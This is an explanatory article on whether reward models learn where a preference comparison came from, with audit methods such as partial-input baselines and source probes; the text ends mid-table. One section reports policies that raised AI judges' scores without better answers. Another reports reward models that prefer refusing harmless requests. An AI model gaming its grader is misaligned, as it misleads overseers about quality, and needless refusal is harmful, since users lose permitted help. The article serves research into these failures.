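# Do reward models learn where a comparison came from instead of which answer is better?

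## How reward models are trained, and what counts as a source

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because a chatbot in training writes far more text than people can grade. For example, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) generated 320,000 responses in each of three training rounds for *RLHF Workflow*, an open training recipe. So developers collect a smaller number of judgments from people or from another AI system, fit a reward model to them, and use it to grade everything else. The language model in training, called the policy, then learns to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

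The judgments usually come as preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Developers often pool pairs from many sources, and the data from each source has its own quirks. For example, a particular chatbot's phrasing may appear mostly in chosen responses, or one group of raters may have had unusual tastes. A reward model can lower its training error by learning these quirks, without getting any better at telling good responses from bad ones.

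### From preference pairs to a policy

Training starts from a language model that already follows instructions. Dong and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single score. They then fitted the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings:

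P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The loss for a pair is −log P, so it is small when the model gives the chosen response a much higher score than the rejected one.

If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the predicted probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would push the chosen score up and the rejected score down much more strongly. Adding 10 to both original scores gives 12.0 and 10.5, but the difference is still 1.5, so the loss is still 0.20.

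Training constrains only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. If a reward model gives a poem 12 and some tax advice 3, that doesn't mean the poem is better, because the training pairs never compared the two. Anything that a source adds equally to the scores of both responses in a pair also cancels out, since training uses only the difference between them.

Next comes the policy. Developers train it to maximise its average score minus a penalty, η times the policy's distance from the model it started as. (The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie.) The ideal solution has a simple form:

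new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(score/η)

Nobody can compute this ideal solution exactly for a real language model, because it involves a sum over every possible response, but it shows how much a small scoring error can matter. Suppose two responses were equally likely at the start and η is 0.1, the value in Dong and colleagues' experiments. If one response scores 0.2 more than the other, it ends up about 7.4 times as likely. A modest but consistent bonus for something irrelevant can therefore change behaviour a lot. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, so experiments are needed to measure how large the change is in practice.

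Reward models and preference pairs can also be used with less training. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same Bradley-Terry formula to fit the policy to the pairs without a separate reward model, so a flaw in the pairs can reach the policy directly. Dong and colleagues combined the approaches. Their reward model ranked the policy's own responses, and the best and worst for each prompt became a new pair for DPO.

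### What goes into a pooled training set

Dong and colleagues also assembled one of the standard pools, which other researchers call Preference 700K. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as around 700,000 pairs from eight sources. The paper reports that language models wrote about 90% of the responses and that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels, so "human feedback" is a loose name for data like this. The appendix to *RLHF Workflow* covers a slightly wider set of ten collections, totaling 848,965 pairs.

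Liu and colleagues filtered about 378,000 public pairs down to 81,973 to make a smaller set, known as Skywork 80K. The table lists the main components of both pools.

| Pool | Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the responses | Who labelled them | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Existing prompt sets | Four language models per prompt | GPT-4 | 340,025 |
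| Dong and colleagues | UltraInteract | Sets of reasoning problems | Language models | GPT-4 | 161,927 |
| Dong and colleagues | HH-RLHF | People talking to an assistant | An early Claude model | People | 115,396 |
| Dong and colleagues | SHP | Reddit users | Reddit users | Reddit users, by votes | 93,301 |
| Dong and colleagues | HelpSteer | People and templates | One in-house language model | People | 37,131 |
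| Skywork 80K | Magpie (four sets) | Llama models | The same Llama models | ArmoRM, a reward model | 59,539 |
| Skywork 80K | HelpSteer2 | Mostly ChatGPT users | People and six language models | People | 7,221 |
| Skywork 80K | WildGuardMix | People and language models | Eight language models | People | 6,709 |

The remaining 8,504 pairs in Skywork 80K come from OffsetBias, a collection built to counter known biases. Its rejected responses, generated by strong models, look well made but contain specific errors.

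Magpie makes up 73% of Skywork 80K, and no person chose between any of its responses. For each comparison, a Llama model generated a prompt and five responses, and ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, picked the best and the worst. The labels therefore include any mistakes ArmoRM makes consistently.

Liu and colleagues found that ArmoRM often rated responses from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from the 70-billion-parameter models, which they attributed to a possible bias in ArmoRM. They subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from those of one larger model before deciding which pairs to keep. Both responses in a Magpie pair come from the same model, so the adjustment changed which pairs they kept but not which response won in each pair. They did not search for the best size of adjustment.

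### Collection, generator and rater group

"Source" can mean three things here, and each pair of responses has all three. The collection is the dataset that one team gathered under one procedure. The generator is the language model or person that wrote a response. The rater group is the people or AI judge whose choices became the labels. For people, this includes how and when the team recruited them.

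*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents PRISM, a dataset built from 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. In an invented example that follows its procedure, a participant in Britain asks whether the country should bring back the death penalty. One model gives arguments for and against, and another says it has no opinions on politics. The participant uses a slider to score the first response 81 and the second 40, so the first becomes the chosen response.

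- **Collection:** PRISM. Kirk and colleagues steered many participants toward values and controversy, and told the models to stay within 50 words. Both responses bear the marks of that.
- **Generator:** two different models, one for each response.
- **Rater group:** the British sample, which the team recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023 to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender.

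At the start of a PRISM conversation, the two responses differ in source only by which model generated them. Later in the conversation, both responses come from the same model, because PRISM continues with whichever model scored highest.

Two of these levels show up in trained reward models. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of PRISM. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five, so they could compare how well the model did on a pair with and without having trained on it. Of the pair features they tested, the identity of the generators, the models that wrote the answers, best predicted the gap. When a usually favoured generator lost a comparison, reward models that had not trained on that pair did much worse on it, while those that had trained on it did better. Verhoeven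 and colleagues conclude that the reward models associate a generator's style with being preferred, and memorise the exceptions.

They repeated the exercise on Community Alignment, a dataset in which one model writes all the responses to a given message, and the raters mattered more there. The reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Those people did not differ from the rest in English proficiency or in the topics they raised. Almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators set up to reach less educated participants.

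This evidence comes from regressions, so it does not establish that the source itself changes the score. Differences in quality could also explain part of the generator result, since some chatbots are better than others and the ones reward models scored highest overlapped with the ones people preferred. However, *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where the scores seem higher than quality justifies. It compared five reward models' average scores for many chatbots with the chatbots' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. The scores and ratings mostly agreed, but a few chatbots, such as a version of Google's Gemma 2 tuned on preference data, scored higher than some models that users rated well above them.

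### Cue, artifact and shortcut

A cue is any feature of the text that a model can detect, such as length, bullet points or a stock apology. An artifact is a cue that predicts the label because of how the data was made. A trained model takes a shortcut when it relies on an artifact instead of the quality it was meant to judge.

WildGuardMix, the safety collection in Skywork 80K, illustrates the difference between a cue, an artifact and a shortcut. Liu and colleagues built its pairs by labeling the refusal as chosen when the prompt is harmful and as rejected when it is benign. Their examples are requests for instructions to make a bomb and to make a cake. The wording of a refusal is a cue, but it is not much use alone when the data include both kinds of prompt, because the correct label also depends on the prompt. If a team kept only the harmful prompts, the refusal would always be the chosen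 response, and its wording would become an artifact. A reward model trained on those pairs that then preferred a refusal to a cake recipe would have learned a shortcut.

Length is harder to classify. In SHP, the Reddit collection, the chosen comment averages 174 tokens (word fragments) and the rejected one 89. In the pairs that use OpenOrca prompts, the chosen response averages 165 tokens and the rejected one 261. Longer Reddit comments may well be more helpful, so some of the gap in SHP could reflect quality. But quality probably doesn't fully explain why the chosen responses are so much longer in one collection and so much shorter in the other.

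The mixture of collections seems to affect what the reward model learns. Dong and colleagues measured the correlation between score and length across responses to the same prompt. It averaged 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an earlier reward model, and 0.06 for theirs. They suggest that part of the improvement came from adding collections in which the shorter response tends to win. The two reward models also had different base models, so the comparison doesn't establish that the added collections lowered the correlation.

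### Reward models beside other kinds of reward in 2026

Reward models are no longer the only common way to score a policy. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that rewards a response only when a program confirms it is correct, as it can for a maths answer. Preference artifacts can't corrupt this check. But as *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) points out, the method only suits tasks that have a known right answer and are easy to verify.

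For everything else, developers need some way to judge quality. One option is an AI judge, a language model that evaluates responses in words. Another is a rubric, a list of specific criteria for a judge to apply. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, finds that rubrics complement automatic checks and extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks.

A policy can learn to raise its grader's scores without giving better answers, and this also happens when the grader is an AI judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against ordinary judges earned ever higher rewards from those judges, while a stronger reference judge began to give them lower scores. AI judges now supply many of the labels used to train reward models, so they are a rater group like any other.

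### The steps of an audit

An auditor with a particular reward model to examine can work in this order. The first two steps need only the data.

1. Work out how a source could give away the preferred response, given the loss and the make-up of the pool.
2. Test the comparisons before training. The main tool is a partial-input baseline, a classifier that gets only part of the input, such as the responses without the prompt.
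3. Measure how recognisable the sources are, using a source probe: a small classifier that tries to read the source from the text or from a model's internal activations.
4. Test whether the trained reward model scores by source, for instance on a held-out source that played no part in training.
5. Find out whether a cue causes the score, by changing the cue and keeping the rest of the response as it was.
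6. Repair the comparisons.
7. Train or edit the reward model so that it ignores the source.
8. Check whether the policy exploits the shortcut, through reinforcement learning or, more cheaply, best-of-n.

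## How a source can give away the preferred response

Recognising a source is useful to a reward model only if it helps predict which response was preferred. Often it doesn't, because most facts about where a pair came from apply equally to both responses.

### Why the collection alone predicts nothing

Suppose a reward model has learned to add a constant b to the score of every response from a certain collection. Training uses only the difference between the two scores in a pair, so when both responses come from that collection, b cancels and does not affect the training loss. The same goes for anything else both responses share, including the prompt and the person who labelled the pair.

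Someone who knows only that a pair of shuffled responses came from HelpSteer can do no better than chance at guessing which one won, because "HelpSteer" describes both equally well.

Training doesn't constrain b, so b may not be zero. A reward model that infers the collection from a response's text might later score two responses to the same prompt, one resembling HelpSteer and the other Reddit, and the constants would then differ. But training doesn't favour a large b, so there's no particular reason to expect one.

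For a source to affect the loss, its contribution has to differ between the two responses. It helps to write the score as a sum, although a real network doesn't keep the parts separate:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b + g(generator of y) + c × f(y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, g is a bonus for a particular generator, f measures a cue such as length, c is the weight the model gives that cue, and q is the rest of the score. Subtracting the rejected score from the chosen one removes b, but leaves the difference in generator bonuses and c times the difference in the cue. A source can therefore reveal the preferred response when the two responses come from different generators, or when the cue's weight depends on the collection or the rater group.

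### Why source alone was enough for chest X-rays

The best-known examples of models that learned the source come from medical imaging, where the source alone predicted the label. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A neural network could identify which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time.

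Zech and colleagues then tried a rule that ignores the patient entirely and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. It reached an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the disease outranks a randomly chosen image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.)

The AUC is also calculated over pairs, each with one image that shows pneumonia and one that doesn't, which makes it easy to contrast with reward models. Based on the hospitals' disease rates and test set sizes, about 73% of the pairs match a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia against an NIH image without it, and the rule gets all of these right. In about 25%, both images come from the same hospital, so the rule can only guess and gets half of them right on average. In the remaining 2%, the NIH image has pneumonia and the Mount Sinai image doesn't, and the rule gets these wrong. Together, these give an AUC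 of about 0.86.

Both responses in a preference pair come from the same collection, so preference pairs are like the single-hospital pairs. The trained pneumonia network also did much worse within a single hospital, scoring 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, compared with 0.931 on the mixed test set.

To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets that varied only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana, which it had not trained on. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the rise from 0.739 to 0.899 at the familiar hospitals is clear enough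 to show that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia when the rates differed.

Every pair in a preference collection has one preferred and one rejected response, so the share of preferred responses, which corresponds to the disease rate, is always 50%. Pairing therefore gives reward models a protection that the X-ray networks lacked.

### Two responses with different generators

The protection fails when the chosen response tends to come from one generator and the rejected response from another. Early COVID-19 detectors were trained on data split by source in the same way. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated a typical dataset, with positive images from scientific papers and websites and negative images from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly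 in that dataset.

The resulting networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the small left/right markers between a positive and a negative image, the predictions shifted toward the diagnosis that usually came with the marker. Swapping random patches shifted them less. Training on the Spanish images instead didn't solve the problem. Those positives and negatives came from the same region but from two separate repositories.

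A recent preference dataset has nearly the same layout. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven scholars spent about a year building Arabic and English data to align models with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. The scholars asked several language models questions, marked the unacceptable answers, and supplied better ones by writing them, editing a model's answer or adapting outside material.

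This produced 5,386 preference pairs. In 4,899 of them, the chosen response counts as expert-authored, and in the other 487, a model wrote it. The rejected responses all come from language models, because the team formed its pairs from model answers that an expert had rejected.

The rule "pick the expert's text" decides 4,899 of the 5,386 pairs correctly (91.0%) and can't decide the other 487. If coin flips settle those, its expected accuracy is (4,899 + 243.5) / 5,386, or 95.5%. A reward model that could recognise the experts' writing could reach that figure on this collection without learning anything about Islamic ethics.

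A reward model could reduce its loss by learning to recognize expert-written responses. If it scores both responses equally, its loss is 0.69 per pair. Adding a bonus of 3 to every expert-written response cuts this to 0.05 on the 4,899 pairs, and a larger bonus cuts it further, because the expert's response is always preferred. The bonus also weakens the training signal for anything else the model could learn from the pairs, including why the expert's response was better. Each pair's gradient with respect to the scores is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the predicted probability of the right answer. The bonus lowers 1 − P from 0.5 to about 0.05, which leaves about a tenth of the signal.

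In the real data, some "human" responses are lightly edited model text, which would be harder to recognise. A language model also corrected the grammar, formatting and style of the finished responses, and the data was also machine-translated. These steps may have removed some of the experts' habits, though editing only one response in a pair can introduce new differences between the two.

There is also no evidence that a model took this shortcut. Sencar and colleagues added the new pairs to a DPO run and did not train a separate reward model. The new pairs made up under 3% of the 195,000 pairs in that run. Judges preferred the resulting model in 28.0% of judgments and a model trained without the new pairs in 20.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortcut could explain this weak result, but so could the small share of new pairs or the judges' frequent disagreements.

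Most pools are less lopsided. If one generator beats another in a fraction p of their pairs, and the reward model has no other information to use, the loss is lowest when the gap between their bonuses is log(p/(1 − p)). The gap is 0.85 for a generator that wins 70% of the time and 2.2 for one that wins 90%. PRISM, where Verhoeven and colleagues found their generator effect, is a milder case of this kind.

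### A cue that works differently in each collection

Even if the same model writes both responses, the collection a comparison came from can help predict the preferred response when combined with another feature, such as length. Suppose a developer pools two collections of equal size. In collection A the longer response wins 80% of the time, and in collection B the shorter response wins 80% of the time.

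A reward model that always prefers the longer response gets 80% of A right and 20% of B, which averages to 50%. Always preferring the shorter response also gives 50%. Neither length alone nor the collection's name alone helps predict the preferred response in this pool.

Together they are quite useful. Suppose the model can tell A from B 95% of the time, perhaps from the topic or format of the prompt, and applies the matching length rule. When it identifies the collection correctly it is right 80% of the time, and when it gets the collection wrong it is right 20% of the time:

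0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

So the model scores 77% without measuring response quality. In the score formula above, c has become positive for A and negative for B. The model will also score 77% on new pairs from A and B, so a held-out test set drawn from the same pool won't reveal the problem.

Testing the model on a third collection, C, might reveal that it relies on the source. The model has no rule for C, so it applies the rule for whichever familiar collection each pair resembles. The table is based on the assumption that this resemblance is unrelated to which response won.

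| How often the longer response wins in C | Share of C's pairs that look like A | Accuracy on C |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 74% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 26% |

In the last row, the model does far worse than guessing. Longer responses usually win in C, but most of C's prompts look like B's, so the model picks the shorter response nine times out of ten. In the second row, C resembles a collection with the same length preference, so the model passes with 74%. Testing on a single new collection can therefore miss the fault.

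How much a reward model gains by recognising the collection depends on the mixture. If A made up 90% of the pool, "longer wins" would already score 74%, and recognising the collection would add only three points. With equal halves, it adds 27. This complicates a common remedy for length bias, which is to add collections where shorter responses win. Dong and colleagues suggested that such collections helped lower the average correlation between score and length in their reward model. Their model may have stopped relying on length, or it may have learned to favour long responses to some prompts and short responses to others, since the two tendencies would cancel in the average.

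An experiment on five real collections of comparisons fits this account without establishing it. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on data about helpfulness, harmlessness, general assistance, web-based answers and summaries. Five models, each trained on one collection, averaged about 69% accuracy on the test sets for their respective collections. Averaging the five models' scores for every response lowered accuracy to 58%, which the researchers took as a sign that the preferences conflict, but a single model trained on all five collections reached 70%.

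A single model could satisfy conflicting collections by working out which one a pair came from. But the collections also involve different tasks, and a model trained only on summaries may be a poor judge of chat, which would lower the average even if the collections didn't conflict. The smallest model that Zeng and colleagues tried, with 1.4 billion parameters, lost about three points when trained on the full mixture. That would be expected if telling the collections apart takes capacity, though a small model might struggle with five tasks even without having to tell them apart.

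### Rater groups that show through their prompts

The rater group can also reveal the preferred response, as the collection does in the length example. Suppose one group of raters usually prefers an answer that takes a position, while another prefers one that lays out both sides. The same rater judges both responses, so the group's identity alone doesn't favor either one. But if the reward model can infer the group, it can predict which style the rater will prefer.

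In many preference datasets, people rate responses to their own prompts, so the topic, spelling and dialect of a prompt contain information about the rater. If the developer instead assigned prompts to raters at random, the prompt would contain no information about the rater, and the model could learn only the raters' average preference.

In the data from Sencar and colleagues, a question's content was strongly linked to the team that wrote it. Three teams of scholars wrote their own questions from a shared list of broad topics. The researchers represented each question as a vector, so that similar questions lay close together, and found its ten nearest neighbours. On average, 79.6% of these neighbours came from the same team as the question, compared with 39.4% expected by chance. One team wrote mostly about theology, while another concentrated on misconceptions about Islam and the life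 of the Prophet.

In the demonstration data collected alongside the preference pairs, one team copied 47.3% of its responses word for word from language models, while another copied 0.2%. If the preference pairs followed the same pattern, a reward model could infer the team from the topic and adjust how much it rewards expert-sounding responses accordingly.

Verhoeven and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their Community Alignment result, that the reward models picked up the raters' education level from their prompts and preferences. This explanation is harder to establish than a generator effect because people who ask different questions may also need different answers.

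### When a reward model should depend on the source

Developers want a reward model to depend on source to some extent. The HH-RLHF collection, for example, has one part about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. A detailed answer should usually win in the helpfulness part, but a refusal may be the better response in the harmlessness part. A reward model that applied the same rule to both parts would misjudge one of them.

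Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, measured how much accuracy reward models lose when they apply the wrong rule. They trained 54 small reward models on the helpfulness part, the harmlessness part or both. On an easy test of ordinary helpfulness, the harmlessness models picked the right response only 17.8% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the helpfulness models. On questions that may look unsafe but that a chatbot should answer, the harmlessness models were right 5.8% of the time.

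Models trained on both parts scored 88.4% on the easy helpfulness test, so they were clearly not applying the harmlessness rule there. They did less well on safety. On one set of requests that a chatbot should decline, they correctly judged only a third of the cases that at least one specialised model had judged correctly. So a pooled reward model can switch between standards, but it may switch at the wrong times.

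Whether a reward model has taken a shortcut depends on which feature makes it switch to preferring a refusal. A user asking how to build a bomb is a good reason to prefer one, even though such requests are more common in one part of the data. The model has taken a shortcut if it prefers a refusal because the conversation is laid out like the harmlessness data. Both kinds of model behave identically on the original collections, but only the one using the shortcut would prefer refusing a harmless request in the harmlessness layout.

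A reward model can also learn to give a bonus to responses from strong generators. This is reasonable when it compares responses from two different generators, since some models write better answers than others. In RLHF, a single policy writes every response, so the bonus for the true generator should cancel, just as the collection's constant does. But the reward model can only infer the generator from the text, so a policy that picks up the phrasing of a favoured chatbot can get the bonus without writing better answers.

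### What makes a correlation spurious

Before reward models became common, researchers in natural language processing had argued about which correlations count as spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a strict answer in *Competency Problems*. They defined a competency problem as a task in which no single feature of the text gives any information about the label. With two labels, each should have a probability of 0.5 given any one word. They argued that language understanding tasks are competency problems, so every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

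The word "amazing" in a film review usually signals praise, but "hardly amazing" and a sarcastic "amazing" don't, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. A model that relies on the word alone has learned how reviewers tend to write rather than how words combine into meaning.

Gardner and colleagues also modelled how people create such correlations. In their model, a writer draws examples from a balanced set, but discards a negative example containing "amazing" with probability r and draws again. The share of positive labels among the remaining examples with that word becomes 1/(2 − r). If the writer discards half of these negative examples, "amazing" predicts a positive label 67% of the time. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 67%.

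Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that this definition groups together correlations that should be treated differently. In a set of reviews by people who like pizza, for example, "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive label. Changing "pizza" to "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. It is also easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult, so a model that relies on "pizza" is much more likely to fail on new data than one that relies on "amazing".

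Eisenstein calls a feature informative if it predicts the label in the data, and calls the label invariant to a feature if changing only that feature would not change the label. The clearest artifacts are features that meet both conditions.

A toy grammar for reviews shows that a word can help predict the sentiment without affecting it, and that the reverse is also possible. If 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative, the food helps predict the sentiment, but swapping it never changes the sentiment. Suppose instead that the writers use "is" and "isn't" equally often in positive and negative reviews, so that "is delicious" appears as often as "isn't disappointing". Then neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment alone, but changing either one reverses it.

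The second case needs an exact balance, which real text almost never has. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word will correlate with the label, and that identifying the correlations that matter requires knowledge of the task. This seems right for preference data. Deleting a chatbot's habitual "I hope this helps!" would hardly ever change which answer is better, so if the phrase predicts the winner, the correlation is spurious under both definitions.

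Length is a harder case because the right label can depend on it. Cutting an explanation in half may remove the part the user needed, and padding it may bury that part, so a reward model that ignored length altogether would lose useful information. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features of this sort, which can mislead a model even though the label partly depends on them, are the more common kind in language tasks, and that neither definition fits them.

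The pooled length example also shows that checking features one at a time can miss a predictive rule. Across the two collections, the longer response wins exactly half the time, and the collection's name alone doesn't predict which response wins. Each feature passes the test that Gardner and colleagues set, but a rule that combines them is right 77% of the time. The correlation with length appears only when the pairs are split by collection.

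## Testing the comparisons before training

An auditor can look for these patterns before anyone trains a reward model. One test is a partial-input baseline, in which the auditor withholds most of the information a simple classifier would need to judge quality and measures how often it still picks the chosen response. If a classifier that receives only the lengths of the two responses picks the chosen one 70% of the time, a reward model could also reach 70% using length alone.

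### Predicting the label from half the input

The method comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The right label depends on both sentences, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than always guessing the most common label.

A classifier that sees only part of each example often does much better than guessing. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this on SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs. Its creators had shown crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write three hypotheses, one for each label. The researchers trained fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and two-word phrases, on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of the test set correctly, compared with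 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

The words that predicted each label suggest how the workers wrote their hypotheses. "Nobody", "never" and "nothing" predicted a contradiction, since adding a negation is an easy way to write one. So did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photo. "Animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" predicted a hypothesis that the caption implied, because a worker can write one by replacing "dog", "guitar" or "beach" with a more general word. Workers often added a detail or a reason to write a hypothesis that the caption neither implied nor contradicted, so "tall" and "because" predicted that label. Those hypotheses also tended to be longer.

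Recipes like these save time for someone who has to write three sentences per caption. Writers may have picked up some of the recipes from their instructions, which included a worked example for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field". The example hypothesis that the caption implied was "There are animals outdoors". The one that it neither implied nor ruled out was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which adds a purpose.

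*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran the test on ten datasets with a neural classifier. The classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them and matched it on the other four. The largest gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had been asked to write the hypotheses. The classifier scored 69.0% on SNLI.

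Two of the other successes had quite different causes. In a dataset called FN+, software had swapped words for supposed paraphrases, and the bad swaps often produced ungrammatical sentences. When Poliak and colleagues checked samples by hand, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier correctly marked as implied were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly marked as not implied. In another dataset, SPR, the classifier scored 86.6% against a baseline of 65.4%, partly by using general knowledge rather than an accident of how the data was made. It could guess that "Experts were sentient" was true and "The campaign was sentient" was false without reading the context.

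An earlier example, the Story Cloze task, is closer to preference data because a model reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. Poliak and colleagues recount that in 2017 Schwartz and colleagues got the best results yet with a simple classifier that ignored the story and compared the writing style of the endings.

Artifacts can also come from individual writers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets written by crowd workers. Models did better when given the writer's ID along with the text, and they could recognise the most productive writers. They often did worse on examples from people who had written none of the training data.

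Datasets written by language models have the same problem. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B rewrite part of SNLI. Classifiers that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96%. These classifiers were stronger than the fastText classifier that scored 67% on human-written hypotheses, so the scores aren't directly comparable. One artifact was the phrase "swimming in a pool", which GPT-4 used in more than 10,000 contradictions.

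### An artifact in the data may not be a shortcut in the model

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the inference models of the time relied heavily on artifacts. They divided each test set into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and hard examples, which it had mislabeled. The best full model they tested, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy examples in SNLI and 72.7% on the hard ones.

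That is a big drop, but 72.7% is still a good score on examples where the hypothesis alone had misled a classifier. DIIN was probably getting a lot of information from the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly with a later model, RoBERTa, in *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*. They wrote 600 examples with edited premises to see whether the model would abandon the answer the hypothesis suggested. They found that it could still take the premise into account, even though its training data was full of artifacts.

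Different models can also treat the same artifact differently. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found ten surface patterns that predicted labels in MultiNLI, then used a language model to remove each pattern from examples without changing the correct label. The edits lowered the predicted probability of the associated label for nine patterns in BERT but only six in RoBERTa. Removing the pattern most strongly associated with a label had no reliable effect on either model, though they had only 27 edited examples to test it.

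If a classifier that sees only the answers' lengths scores 70% on a preference collection, a reward model could also score 70% on it using length alone. Tests on the trained model can show whether a particular reward model relies on length.

### The procedure for preference pairs

The same approach carries over to reward model data with a few changes.

1. Take one collection at a time and set aside a tenth of its prompts for testing. Keep all pairs that share a prompt together, because some collections use the same response in several pairs.
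2. Shuffle the order of the two responses in every pair, so that guessing gives 50%. As a check, train a classifier on the prompt alone. If it scores above 50%, the order is still giving the label away.
3. Train three classifiers: one on the lengths of the responses, one on their word counts, and a small language model on both responses without the prompt.
4. Compare each score with 50%, and with the score of the same small language model when it also gets the prompt.
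5. Test each classifier, without retraining it, on the held-out pairs from every other collection.

The length and word-count classifiers can use a simple formula:

P(first response wins) = sigmoid(w · (f(first) − f(second)))

Here f lists the features of a response and w gives each one a weight. For length, f is a single number, and for word counts it has one entry for each word in the vocabulary. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with visible features in place of a neural network, so each classifier is in effect a tiny reward model. The auditor can sort the weights to see which words help a response win.

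A classifier that is only guessing will usually score within 98/√n percentage points of 50% on n test pairs, so chance affects scores more on small test sets. A tenth of the 7,221 HelpSteer2 pairs in Skywork 80K is 722 pairs, which gives a margin of 3.6 points. A score of 53% on those pairs would be little evidence that the classifier does better than guessing.

Results from the classifier that gets the responses without the prompt need the most careful interpretation. A response alone often reveals something about its quality, whereas a hypothesis alone should reveal almost nothing about whether a premise implies it. A rambling answer that contradicts itself is bad whatever the user asked. The response also usually reveals the topic of the prompt. A score above 50% is therefore normal, much as general knowledge legitimately helped the classifier on SPR. The score is more worrying if adding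 the prompt barely improves it, since that suggests the labels hardly depend on what the user wanted.

An auditor can repeat the procedure for other kinds of source by splitting the data by rater group or by which two generators wrote the answers. If the data records the generators' names, a table of how often each generator's answers beat the others' is also worth making and requires no training.

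### Reading the cross-source table

The last step produces a table like the one below, which uses invented numbers. Each row is a word-count classifier trained on one collection, and each column is the collection used to test it.

| Trained on | Tested on A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 68% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| B | 69% | 70% | 36% | 49% | 51% |
| C | 34% | 35% | 69% | 50% | 49% |
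| D | 52% | 50% | 49% | 88% | 50% |
| E | 50% | 51% | 50% | 49% | 51% |

The classifiers for A and B work on each other's pairs, so similar words distinguish the preferred answers in both collections. Those words might reflect quality, but if the same AI judge labelled both collections, they might equally reflect that judge's preferences, and the table can't show which.

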